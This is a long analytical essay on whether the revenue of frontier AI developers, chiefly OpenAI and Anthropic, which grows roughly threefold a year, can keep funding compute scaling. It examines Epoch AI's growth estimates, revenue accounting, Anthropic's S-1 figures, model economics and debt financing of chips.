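# The tripling of frontier AI company revenues and whether it can sustain investment in scaling

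## The claim that AI revenues triple every year, and why it matters for scaling

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the best available. They earn money from subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools, and from businesses that pay for metered use of their models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that studies the direction of AI, has estimated that the leading developers' revenue roughly triples every year. This matters for scaling because training better models has so far meant buying far more computing power, or compute. The argument is that revenue tripling every year would cover the cost.

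In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI observed that AI revenues had tripled each year "in the last couple of years" and that the same pace would take them to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. At the time, OpenAI's revenue was running at $13 billion a year and Anthropic's at $5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). If their combined $18 billion tripled every year, it would reach $486 billion by August 2028. The main difficulty is that two years of data are a short base for a forecast of that length.

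Epoch AI's publications differ in authority. Its data insights are short pieces, each about one chart, with notes on data and method. In one of them, Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.2 times a year to OpenAI's revenue. Its weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, was introduced in *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) as less formal than a full paper or technical report. The newsletter's page carries a notice that posts reflect their authors' views and that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. One such post, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), reported that OpenAI had tripled its revenue in the year to August 2026. The post's numbers come from public reports, but the interpretation is You and Bye's own.

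### Why scaling needs growing sums of money

Scaling means making AI models more capable by using more compute, both to train them and to run them. A developer can train a larger model, train it for longer, or let the finished model do more computation before it answers. New algorithms and better data help too, but Epoch AI argues that they matter mostly because they let developers put more compute to good use. (It also calls this a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than forecast if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.)

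The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Chips improve every year, so the cost rises more slowly than the compute, but still steeply. Epoch AI expects the cluster of chips for such a training run to cost about $200 billion. A developer can use one cluster for many models, so the cost assigned to any single model would be far lower, in the billions, but someone must still put up the $200 billion first.

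Epoch AI's forecast that compute can stay on its trend until 2030 therefore depends on investment continuing to grow. Revenue is one of the main reasons to think that it might. A developer with more sales can rent more chips, and rising sales are evidence to investors that the next, more expensive model will also sell. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI.

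### What "revenue" covers

The tripling claim covers only a few companies and leaves out much of the money made from AI. In a data insight on 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI counted only a company's sales of its own models to outside customers. That rule excludes whatever Google Search gains from Google DeepMind's models, as well as what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's models in its Copilot products. Microsoft's AI sales were perhaps the largest of all, reportedly $13 billion a year in January 2025. Epoch's later data collection has focused on companies with no other large business, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a sensible choice for studying scaling, because Google can pay for training with its advertising income, while companies without such income depend on AI sales to pay for compute.

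Even for these two companies, "revenue" can mean two quite different numbers. Recognized revenue is what a company books in a stated period under accounting rules, such as the $16.8 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites from Bloomberg. Annualized revenue, or the run rate, scales the revenue of a recent short period up to a full year. Most of the headline figures are run rates.

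Companies have no standard way to calculate a run rate. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its method, and notes that companies may start from a quarter, a month or even a single day. Some companies instead publish annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch's database lists it separately from annualized revenue, according to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), though the two are probably close for most AI companies.

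For a company whose sales are flat, the run rate and the year's recognized revenue are the same. For a company that is growing fast they are far apart, because the run rate at the end of the year reflects the best month and the year's total includes all the weaker months before it. Suppose revenue grows smoothly by a factor *k* over the year and ends at a run rate of *E*. It began the year at *E/k*, and adding up the revenue over the whole year gives

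total for the year = *E* × (1 − 1/*k*) / ln *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *k* = 3 the total is (2/3)/1.099, or about 61% of the year-end run rate. A company that merely doubles books 72% of it, and one that grows tenfold books only 39%.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 allow a rough check of the formula. Its run rate at the end of the year was $21.4 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, and The Decoder gives $13 billion as the company's reported forecast for the whole year. The forecast is 61% of the run rate, almost exactly what the formula gives for a tripling. The match is a little lucky, because the run rate more than tripled. It was $6 billion a year earlier, according to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*, which quotes Reuters. For that growth, the formula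 predicts revenue of about $12 billion for the year, which is still within a billion dollars or so of the forecast.

None of this changes the growth rate, as long as one uses a single measure. Under steady tripling, the year-end run rate and the annual revenue total both triple each year. Mixing the two measures can overstate growth. For example, a company whose run rate grows from 10 to 30 in one year and from 30 to 90 in the next books about 18 in revenue in the first year. Comparing that 18 with the later run rate of 90 gives fivefold growth, even though each measure only tripled.

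The distinction between run rate and annual revenue matters even more for paying bills, because a company pays for a year's compute out of that year's revenue, not its December run rate. Epoch AI cited reports that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion. A run rate of $21.4 billion makes that bill look affordable, but revenue of about $13 billion would not cover it.

### Gross and net booking

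A second difference concerns sales through cloud companies. Many businesses buy access to AI models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which host the models, collect the payment and pass part of it to the developer. Under gross booking, the developer records the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. Under net booking, it records only its own share. If a customer pays $1 and the developer keeps 20 cents, as Semafor reports for OpenAI, the sale adds $1 to revenue under gross booking and 20 cents under net booking.

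Accounting rules allow both gross and net booking. The choice depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, or is closer to an agent in somebody else's sale. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and books partner sales gross, while OpenAI books some of its partner sales net. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, who points out that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

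This technicality changed a widely reported figure by $20 billion in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure had been "grossed up" to Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies, and it reached the press without that explanation.

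If OpenAI kept 20 cents of every dollar of sales through partners, the extra $20 billion implies that customers were spending about $25 billion a year on its models this way, of which OpenAI booked $5 billion. This is a rough estimate, since actual shares vary between partners. Switching Anthropic to net booking would have a much smaller effect. A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that it would lower revenue by 6 to 10%.

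So the two companies' figures are not directly comparable, and adding them is not quite right either. The combined run rate of $105 billion that You and Bye give for August 2026 adds about $65 billion at Anthropic, booked gross, to about $40 billion at OpenAI, booked net, a mismatch they flag in a footnote. Restating Anthropic's revenue as net would lower the total to roughly $98–101 billion, while restating OpenAI's as gross would raise it, perhaps by a larger amount.

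Differences in how companies count revenue distort growth rates less than levels, provided that each company keeps the same method and sells a steady share through partners. Growth rates become misleading when a company switches methods partway through a series. Comparing OpenAI's $40 billion in August with the $70 billion in September would give growth of 75% in about a month, when the like-for-like figure was 25%. Net revenue is more useful for judging how much compute a developer can fund, since the developer cannot spend the part of a sale that the cloud company keeps.

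### The argument from revenue to continued scaling

With the terms fixed, the argument that revenue growth can sustain scaling comes down to four premises:

1. The revenue of frontier developers grows about threefold a year.
2. Their spending on compute grows at a similar rate.
3. Their sales, together with money that investors, lenders and suppliers advance against future sales, cover that spending.
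4. Revenue keeps growing at this pace.

Therefore investment in scaling can continue.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing by a factor of four a year at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. In an August 2026 *Gradient Updates* post listed on the same page, Campbell Hutcheson argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to scaling.

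The premises in the list are less independent than they look. According to Slashdot, Friar said that OpenAI's revenue had closely tracked its computing capacity, which rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 while annualized revenue went from $6 billion to over $20 billion. Both slightly more than tripled. This could mean that revenue pays for compute, but it could equally mean that compute makes revenue possible, since a company short of chips has to turn customers away or limit their usage. In the second case, tripling sales result partly from tripling expenditure, and a developer that cut back on compute to save money would lose some of the growth that was meant to pay for it.

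If a developer's revenue and spending grow at the same rate, the gap between them grows at that rate too. Suppose a developer starts with revenue of 10 and compute spending of 15, and both triple every year. Revenue goes 10, 30, 90 and spending goes 15, 45, 135. Spending is always one and a half times revenue, so outside funding always covers a third of the bill, but the amount it has to cover goes 5, 15, 45.

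The gap is also very sensitive to small differences in growth, because it is what remains after subtracting one large number from another.

| Growth per year | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 2 | Gap in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue 3x, spending 3x | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Revenue 2x, spending 3x | 5 | 25 | 95 |
| Revenue 3x, spending 2.5x | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

If revenue only doubles each year while spending triples, outsiders have to provide 95 in the third year, more than twice as much as before. This case matters because developers commit to data centers and chips well before they know their sales. If revenue triples and spending grows 2.5-fold each year, the gap almost closes by the third year.

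Outside investors who cover the gap between revenue and spending expect a return, so the premise about financing depends on the premise that growth lasts. A developer that spends one and a half times its revenue every year can never repay them from its own sales, however large those sales become. Early investors can get their money back by selling their shares to later ones, and lenders can roll over their loans, but spending must eventually grow more slowly than revenue. Today's investors are betting that this will happen while revenue is still rising, and because the developer has decided it has enough compute rather than because it couldn't raise the next, larger sum.

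## How Epoch AI estimated the growth rate, and how the estimate has held up

Epoch AI has published at least four estimates of revenue growth, the first covering 2023 and 2024 and the latest from August 2026. All of them start from press reports and company announcements, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its accounts. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public, so half of the data can now be checked. The estimates measured past growth fairly well. As forecasts, they were very good for OpenAI until the autumn of 2026 but much too low for Anthropic.

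### Revenues in 2023 and 2024

For the first estimate, Epoch AI gathered about half a dozen dated reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue and four of Anthropic's, typically from investor materials or company leaders. It then fitted exponential growth to each company's figures:

*R(t)* = *R₀* × *g*^*t*

where *R₀* is revenue at the start, *t* is time in years and *g* is the growth factor per year. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so fitting it means finding the line that passes closest to the reports. OpenAI needed two pieces, because its revenue jumped when it began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023.

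The reports could be wrong about both the amount and the date, so Epoch AI allowed for errors of about 30% in revenue and two weeks in timing. It drew random values within those margins and refitted the curve, repeating this 1,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The spread of the results gave its uncertainty range. Anthropic's growth needed an extra allowance for uncertainty because its first two reports ($100 million in October 2023 and $875 million in January 2025) were more than a year apart, and growth could have come early or late in that gap.

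Google DeepMind's revenue was much harder to estimate. Its official 2023 revenue of £1.5 billion consisted of payments from other parts of Google, which don't measure sales to customers. Epoch AI instead compared Gemini's app users, downloads and web visits with those of ChatGPT and Claude, and assumed that each visit or user brought in similar revenue, to within a factor of five either way, so the top of the range is 25 times the bottom. The results for OpenAI and Anthropic came within 15% of other public estimates, while those for Google DeepMind differed by 48 to 85%. I would put little weight on the Google figures, and the tripling claim does not depend on them.

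The compute forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, relied on AI companies tripling their revenue each year. One reader objected that this trend seemed to come from two numbers for one company, OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. A defender replied that Epoch AI had several data points per year, but conceded that the phrase "last few years" was perhaps an overstatement. The additional data points show how smooth the growth was, but they all fall within the same two years, so the record is still short.

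A least-squares fit to the same four reports gives Anthropic revenue of roughly $70 million in 2023 and $430 million in 2024, with growth of about 6x a year. The actual totals in Anthropic's accounts were $41 million and $386 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The fit is only 11% too high for 2024, but it is far too high for 2023, most of which came before the first report. Because its starting point is too high, the fit underestimates growth, which was actually more than ninefold between the two years.

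### OpenAI's growth since the end of 2023

The 3.2x figure comes from a second analysis, made after August 2025, in which Epoch AI asked whether OpenAI had grown at one steady rate or at two. Two rates will always fit the data at least as well as one, just as a bent line can follow a set of points more closely than a straight one. The question is whether the improvement is large enough to justify the added complexity. Epoch AI used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) to decide:

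BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of data points, *p* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *L* is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. Allowing one break adds two quantities, the date of the break and the second growth rate, so the two-rate model scores lower only if it makes the data more than *n* times as likely as the one-rate model does. With 20 reports, for example, it would have to make them more than 20 times as likely.

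Epoch AI chose the two-rate model, with the break at the end of 2023. OpenAI's revenue was growing 13.8x a year before the break and 3.2x a year after it. Leaving out the earlier boom lowered the estimate substantially. A single rate from $210 million at the start of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025 would be about 4.9x a year.

The later rate can be checked by hand. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion to $13 billion in 19 months, a factor of 6.5, which is about 3.3x a year (6.5^(12/19)). But Epoch AI's earlier dataset put OpenAI's revenue at $1.6 billion at the end of 2023. That starting figure gives 3.8x a year, well above the published 90% interval of 3.0 to 3.4.

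The interval is this narrow because Epoch AI computed it by resampling its own list of reports 5,000 times, leaving some out and repeating others, and refitting the line each time. This measures how much the result depends on any particular report, but it can't detect an error that runs through many of them or a disagreement with figures that are not on the list. The fitted line uses every report, so a wrong starting figure would shift it less than it shifts the hand calculation. Still, "roughly three to four" is a safer reading than "3.0 to 3.4".

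A better test is what happened next. Extending the 3.2x trend from $13 billion in August 2025 gives the following, with run rates in billions of dollars:

| Date | 3.2x trend | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 21 | 21.4 |
| End of February 2026 | 26 | over 25 |
| Mid-August 2026 | 44 | over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | 50 | about 50 |
| End of November 2026 | 61 | about 50 |

The February figure is from Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, and the August one is from You and Bye. For fourteen months, a very simple extrapolation stayed close to the reported numbers. But Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, and about 20% below internal expectations. This implies that the company had expected a little over $60 billion, almost exactly on the trend.

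Rounding could hide some growth, since "about 50" might mean 48 in September and 52 in November, but it is unlikely to hide the 20% rise every two months needed to triple in a year. OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, but that quarter ended just as the flat period began. Since the end of 2025, OpenAI has grown at an annual pace of about 2.5x.

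### Anthropic's faster growth

In early 2026 Epoch AI compared how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues had grown since each company first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI's had grown 3.4x a year and Anthropic's 10x (90% interval 8 to 12). If both rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion in annualized revenue.

The fitted lines account for 99% of the variation in OpenAI's data and 98% in Anthropic's (R² of 0.99 and 0.98). These close fits are weaker evidence than they sound, because almost any series that keeps rising quickly will lie close to some exponential, and Anthropic's data covered only about a year. Companies also choose when to announce a run rate, and they are more likely to do so after a good month.

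Epoch AI acknowledged that extrapolating was risky, since growth this fast often slows and both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026 (about 2.2x at OpenAI and 4x or less at Anthropic). It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7x a year since July 2025, which would have moved the crossover to December.

Instead, Anthropic's growth sped up. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by April 6 and over $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026). It probably passed OpenAI in April, four months ahead of Epoch AI's central estimate but within the 90% range of February 2026 to April 2027. Muppidi reports that in mid-December Anthropic had projected $32 billion for the end of 2026.

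*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan 2026) reports, from an amendment to the S-1, that Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion by October 31. Growth of 10x a year from $9 billion, an extrapolation that looked aggressive in early 2026, would have given $61 billion by that date, which is about 25% too low. The more cautious rate of 7x would have given $46 billion, about 43% too low.

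### The combined series

Part of Anthropic's growth may have come from winning customers from OpenAI, which brings no new money into the industry. You and Bye therefore added the two companies together:

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
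| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |

On these numbers, "tripling" describes growth in 2024 but understates growth since then. The latest rate, 7.5x a year, assumes that the companies' 3.5-fold growth over part of a year continues at the same pace for a full twelve months. It also depends on the exact dates of the reports. Counting from January to the end of July gives 8.6x, and counting to the post's publication on August 27 gives 6.8x.

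The combined rate can also rise when neither company speeds up, because it is an average of the two companies' growth factors, weighted by their revenue at the start of the period. In 2025 OpenAI went from $6 billion to $21.4 billion, or 3.6x, and Anthropic from $1 billion to $9 billion, or 9x. OpenAI started with six-sevenths of the revenue, so the pair grew only 4.3x. (You and Bye get 4.7x because they start from $6.5 billion rather than $7 billion.) By the start of 2026, Anthropic had 30% of the total. If OpenAI had kept growing at 3.4x and Anthropic at 10x, the combined rate for 2026 would have been about 5.4x, because Anthropic had more weight in the average. The rest of the increase came from Anthropic's acceleration.

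A more basic worry is that Epoch AI tracks OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell the most, and companies chosen for their success will show fast growth. This is a good reason not to expect a typical AI company to triple its revenue. It matters less for the total, because the other specialist developers are too small to change it much. Epoch AI believed that none of them made more than $100 million in 2024, and You and Bye put each of them below $1 billion a year as of late 2025 or 2026. Google is the only omitted company large enough to change the total substantially.

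### Checking the run rates against Anthropic's accounts

Some critics did not believe Anthropic's numbers. Willison mentions the writer Ed Zitron, who was extremely skeptical of the $30 billion figure. Willison replied that Anthropic had given these numbers to investors, that lying to them would be securities fraud, and that the S-1 would show the real figures anyway.

Anthropic's recognized revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports. To compare this with the run rates, the earlier formula for a year's revenue needs only a small change, so that it covers a period of any length:

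revenue = *T* × (*E* − *S*) / ln(*E*/*S*)

where *T* is the length of the period in years, and *S* and *E* are the run rates at its start and end. Going from $9 billion to $30 billion between January 1 and April 6, for example, implies 0.26 × 21 / 1.204, or about $4.5 billion.

The table applies this to each period between reports. Besides the figures above, it uses $4 billion for July 2025 (from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*), $65 billion for the end of July 2026, and Ehsan's estimate of $71 billion for the end of September. If a report gives only a month, I use the middle of that month. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

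| Period | Implied by run rates | Recognized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

Recognized revenue was higher than the run rates implied every time, by about 15% at first and 3% most recently. Different guesses about the dates would change the implied figures by several percent, but there is no sign that the run rates exaggerated sales. If anything, they were slightly low, probably because a company that announces "more than $30 billion" may already be well above that amount.

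The leaks were accurate too. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cited documents seen by Bloomberg that put revenue at $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second. The filed accounts match both figures. Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. The final figure was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

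Some questions about the numbers remain. Both the run rate and the accounts include partner sales at their gross value, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, and it presumably can't count on keeping those sales. OpenAI has filed no accounts. Its figures come from the same kinds of sources as Anthropic's, which is mildly reassuring, but the $70 billion report in September showed that a genuine leaked figure can still be misleading.

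The match with Anthropic's accounts also eases a concern about Epoch AI's independence. Epoch AI discloses on its funding page that it has done several commissioned projects for OpenAI, including developing the FrontierMath benchmark, and a small commissioned pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, and it publishes its data and much of its code, so anyone can redo the fits. I see no sign that these ties affected the growth rates, and the estimates for Anthropic erred on the low side. The ties could more easily influence which trends Epoch AI studies and how much importance it gives them.

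### Growth in late 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter is still faster than tripling each year, which requires 32%. But quarterly growth is slow to show a change, because it compares average revenue over three months with the average over the previous three. The run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, or 25% in three months, an annual pace of 2.4x.

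Even that pace is uncertain, because a single strong or weak month can change the estimate. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half. Anthropic annualizes these sales from only 28 days of data. Ehsan estimates that the run rate grew 14% in October, after rising only about 9% in August and September combined.

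Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives a combined run rate of about $131 billion at the end of October. That is up from $105 billion in the August update, an annual pace of 2.4x to 2.9x, depending on whether the earlier figure is for the end of July or the middle of August. This pace is slightly below a tripling and well below the 7.5x of early 2026. But the combined run rate is already 4.4 times the $30 billion at the start of the year, so 2026 will beat a tripling unless the run rate falls by almost a third before the end of December.

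## Whether AI developers can pay for growing compute from sales and borrowing

Compute spending has grown a little faster than revenue at OpenAI but much more slowly than revenue at Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue has therefore exceeded its compute spending since early 2026, while OpenAI still depends on outside funding.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 entry by Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over that period, its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from more than $10 to just under 60 cents.

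Most of this change happened within a year. The table combines the revenue figures with compute costs, both in billions of dollars. The compute costs for 2025 come from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), those for the first half of 2026 from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), and those for the second quarter from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

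| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | $1.41 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | nearly 10 | about $1.70 |

The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic ran short of capacity. About half of its compute bill, $5.0 billion, went to short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones.

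OpenAI spent over $15 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. If OpenAI's annualized revenue grows from $21.4 billion to $50 billion over the year, its 2026 revenue would be about $34 billion. It would then spend almost $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from about $1.15 in 2025.

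### Research and inference

AI developers spend money on compute for inference and for research. Inference, which means running a trained model for users, grows with usage and mostly earns money straight away. Research compute is used for experiments and for training new models, and earns nothing until those models go on sale. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. These add up to slightly less than the $7.3 billion in Anthropic's own accounts, so the split is approximate.

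The final training run of a released model uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On H100 chips rented at $2.50 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, or 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and unreleased models, and they can't neatly assign those costs to one product.

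### Whether revenue drives compute or compute drives revenue

OpenAI's computing capacity and annualized revenue both tripled in 2024, from 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in 2023, and both rose again in 2025, according to Friar (2026) in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar describes a cycle in which revenue funds more compute, and writes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

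Her figures are consistent with compute raising revenue or with revenue raising compute. They are also consistent with better models raising both, since better models attract customers and make investors more willing to pay for chips.

OpenAI's sales alone can't have paid for its compute in 2025, because its cloud bill was larger than its revenue. Investors covered the difference, and revenue helped mostly by making them willing to do so. There is also good evidence that compute was scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending by the largest cloud companies was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic also paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which it is unlikely to have done if it had idle chips.

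But the revenue from a given amount of compute varies. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI had planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, but its revenue stalled that autumn. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who were not spending more. A shortage of compute can limit sales, but buying more won't help much if customers prefer a rival's model.

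### Whether a model earns back its cost

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated what OpenAI earned from GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish results for individual models, so the estimate counted all the company's sales while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August 7 to December 11, 2025.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | −4 |
| **Gross profit** | **2** |
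| Staff outside research, marketing and administration | −1.7 |
| **Profit before research** | **about 0** |

The gross margin, or the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving users, was about 30%. Sevilla and colleagues lowered this estimate in March 2026, after learning that inference had cost more than they thought. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which probably turned break-even into a loss.

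OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before it launched GPT-5. During its four months as the flagship model, GPT-5 earned a gross profit of $2 billion, or 40% of that spending. At the same monthly profit, covering the full amount would have taken ten months.

The estimate has some weaknesses. Its 30% margin is inferred from a reported margin of 33% for the whole of 2025 and the assumption that inference costs rose in line with revenue. The choice of four months of research is also somewhat arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. Some of that research will have helped later models, and GPT-5 also benefited from earlier work.

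The margin also reflects the cost of serving free users. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025, against revenue of $13.1 billion, so its margin on paying users was about 66%. Advertising may eventually cover the cost of free users, but in August 2026 it was bringing in only about $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each model pays for itself even while the company loses money. This is possible. Suppose that a model costs 1 to develop and earns a gross profit of 2 the following year, and that each new model costs and earns three times as much as the last. In the second year the company earns 2 and spends 3. In the third it earns 6 and spends 9, so its loss triples from 1 to 3 even though each model earns twice what it cost.

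Let *m* be a model's gross profit divided by its development cost, and let *g* be the factor by which development cost grows from one model to the next. A model pays for itself if *m* is above 1, but the company covers its research spending only if *m* is above *g*. For GPT-5, *m* was about 0.4, so on these estimates Altman's claim was false for that model. GPT-5 could still have been a good investment, because it attracted customers and funding, and the research carried over to its successors.

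A developer that cut research to turn a profit would stop scaling, because research spending pays for the next, larger model. The claim that developers could become profitable this way whenever they liked is also doubtful. OpenAI in late 2025 would only have broken even, before paying Microsoft, and it would soon have lost customers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months. Losing customers is less of a concern for the industry as a whole, since existing models would stay competitive if nobody could afford to train better ones.

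### Profits and losses in the third quarter of 2026

Both companies report an adjusted operating result that excludes stock-based pay. Anthropic's also excludes non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
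| Operating result with those items included | −13.5 | −0.6 |

OpenAI's margin improved from −150% in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report from 金融界 that cites The Wall Street Journal. Its loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply that costs rose by about a quarter, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by almost half. If both had kept growing at those rates, revenue would have caught up with costs in about a year, but revenue has been flat since September.

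Sevilla and colleagues compare AI developers with Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over fourteen years before its first profitable year. OpenAI's adjusted losses for two quarters total $21 billion.

Anthropic's adjusted profit was slightly higher than in the second quarter, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and short-term compute raised costs. Anthropic still paid for its current research out of current sales and had money left over, which means that its *m*, as defined above, was higher than its *g*.

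Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it would have to hand over became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company, and the debt disappears when the lender takes the shares.

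### Borrowing against future revenue

A developer without the cash to buy chips can lease them from a company that borrows to buy them. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the US. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan.

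Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors, who have a claim on the racks if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover part of the investors' losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom backstop |
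|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The backstop could be worth at most 2.75 percentage points, the difference between A2 and B, because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year.

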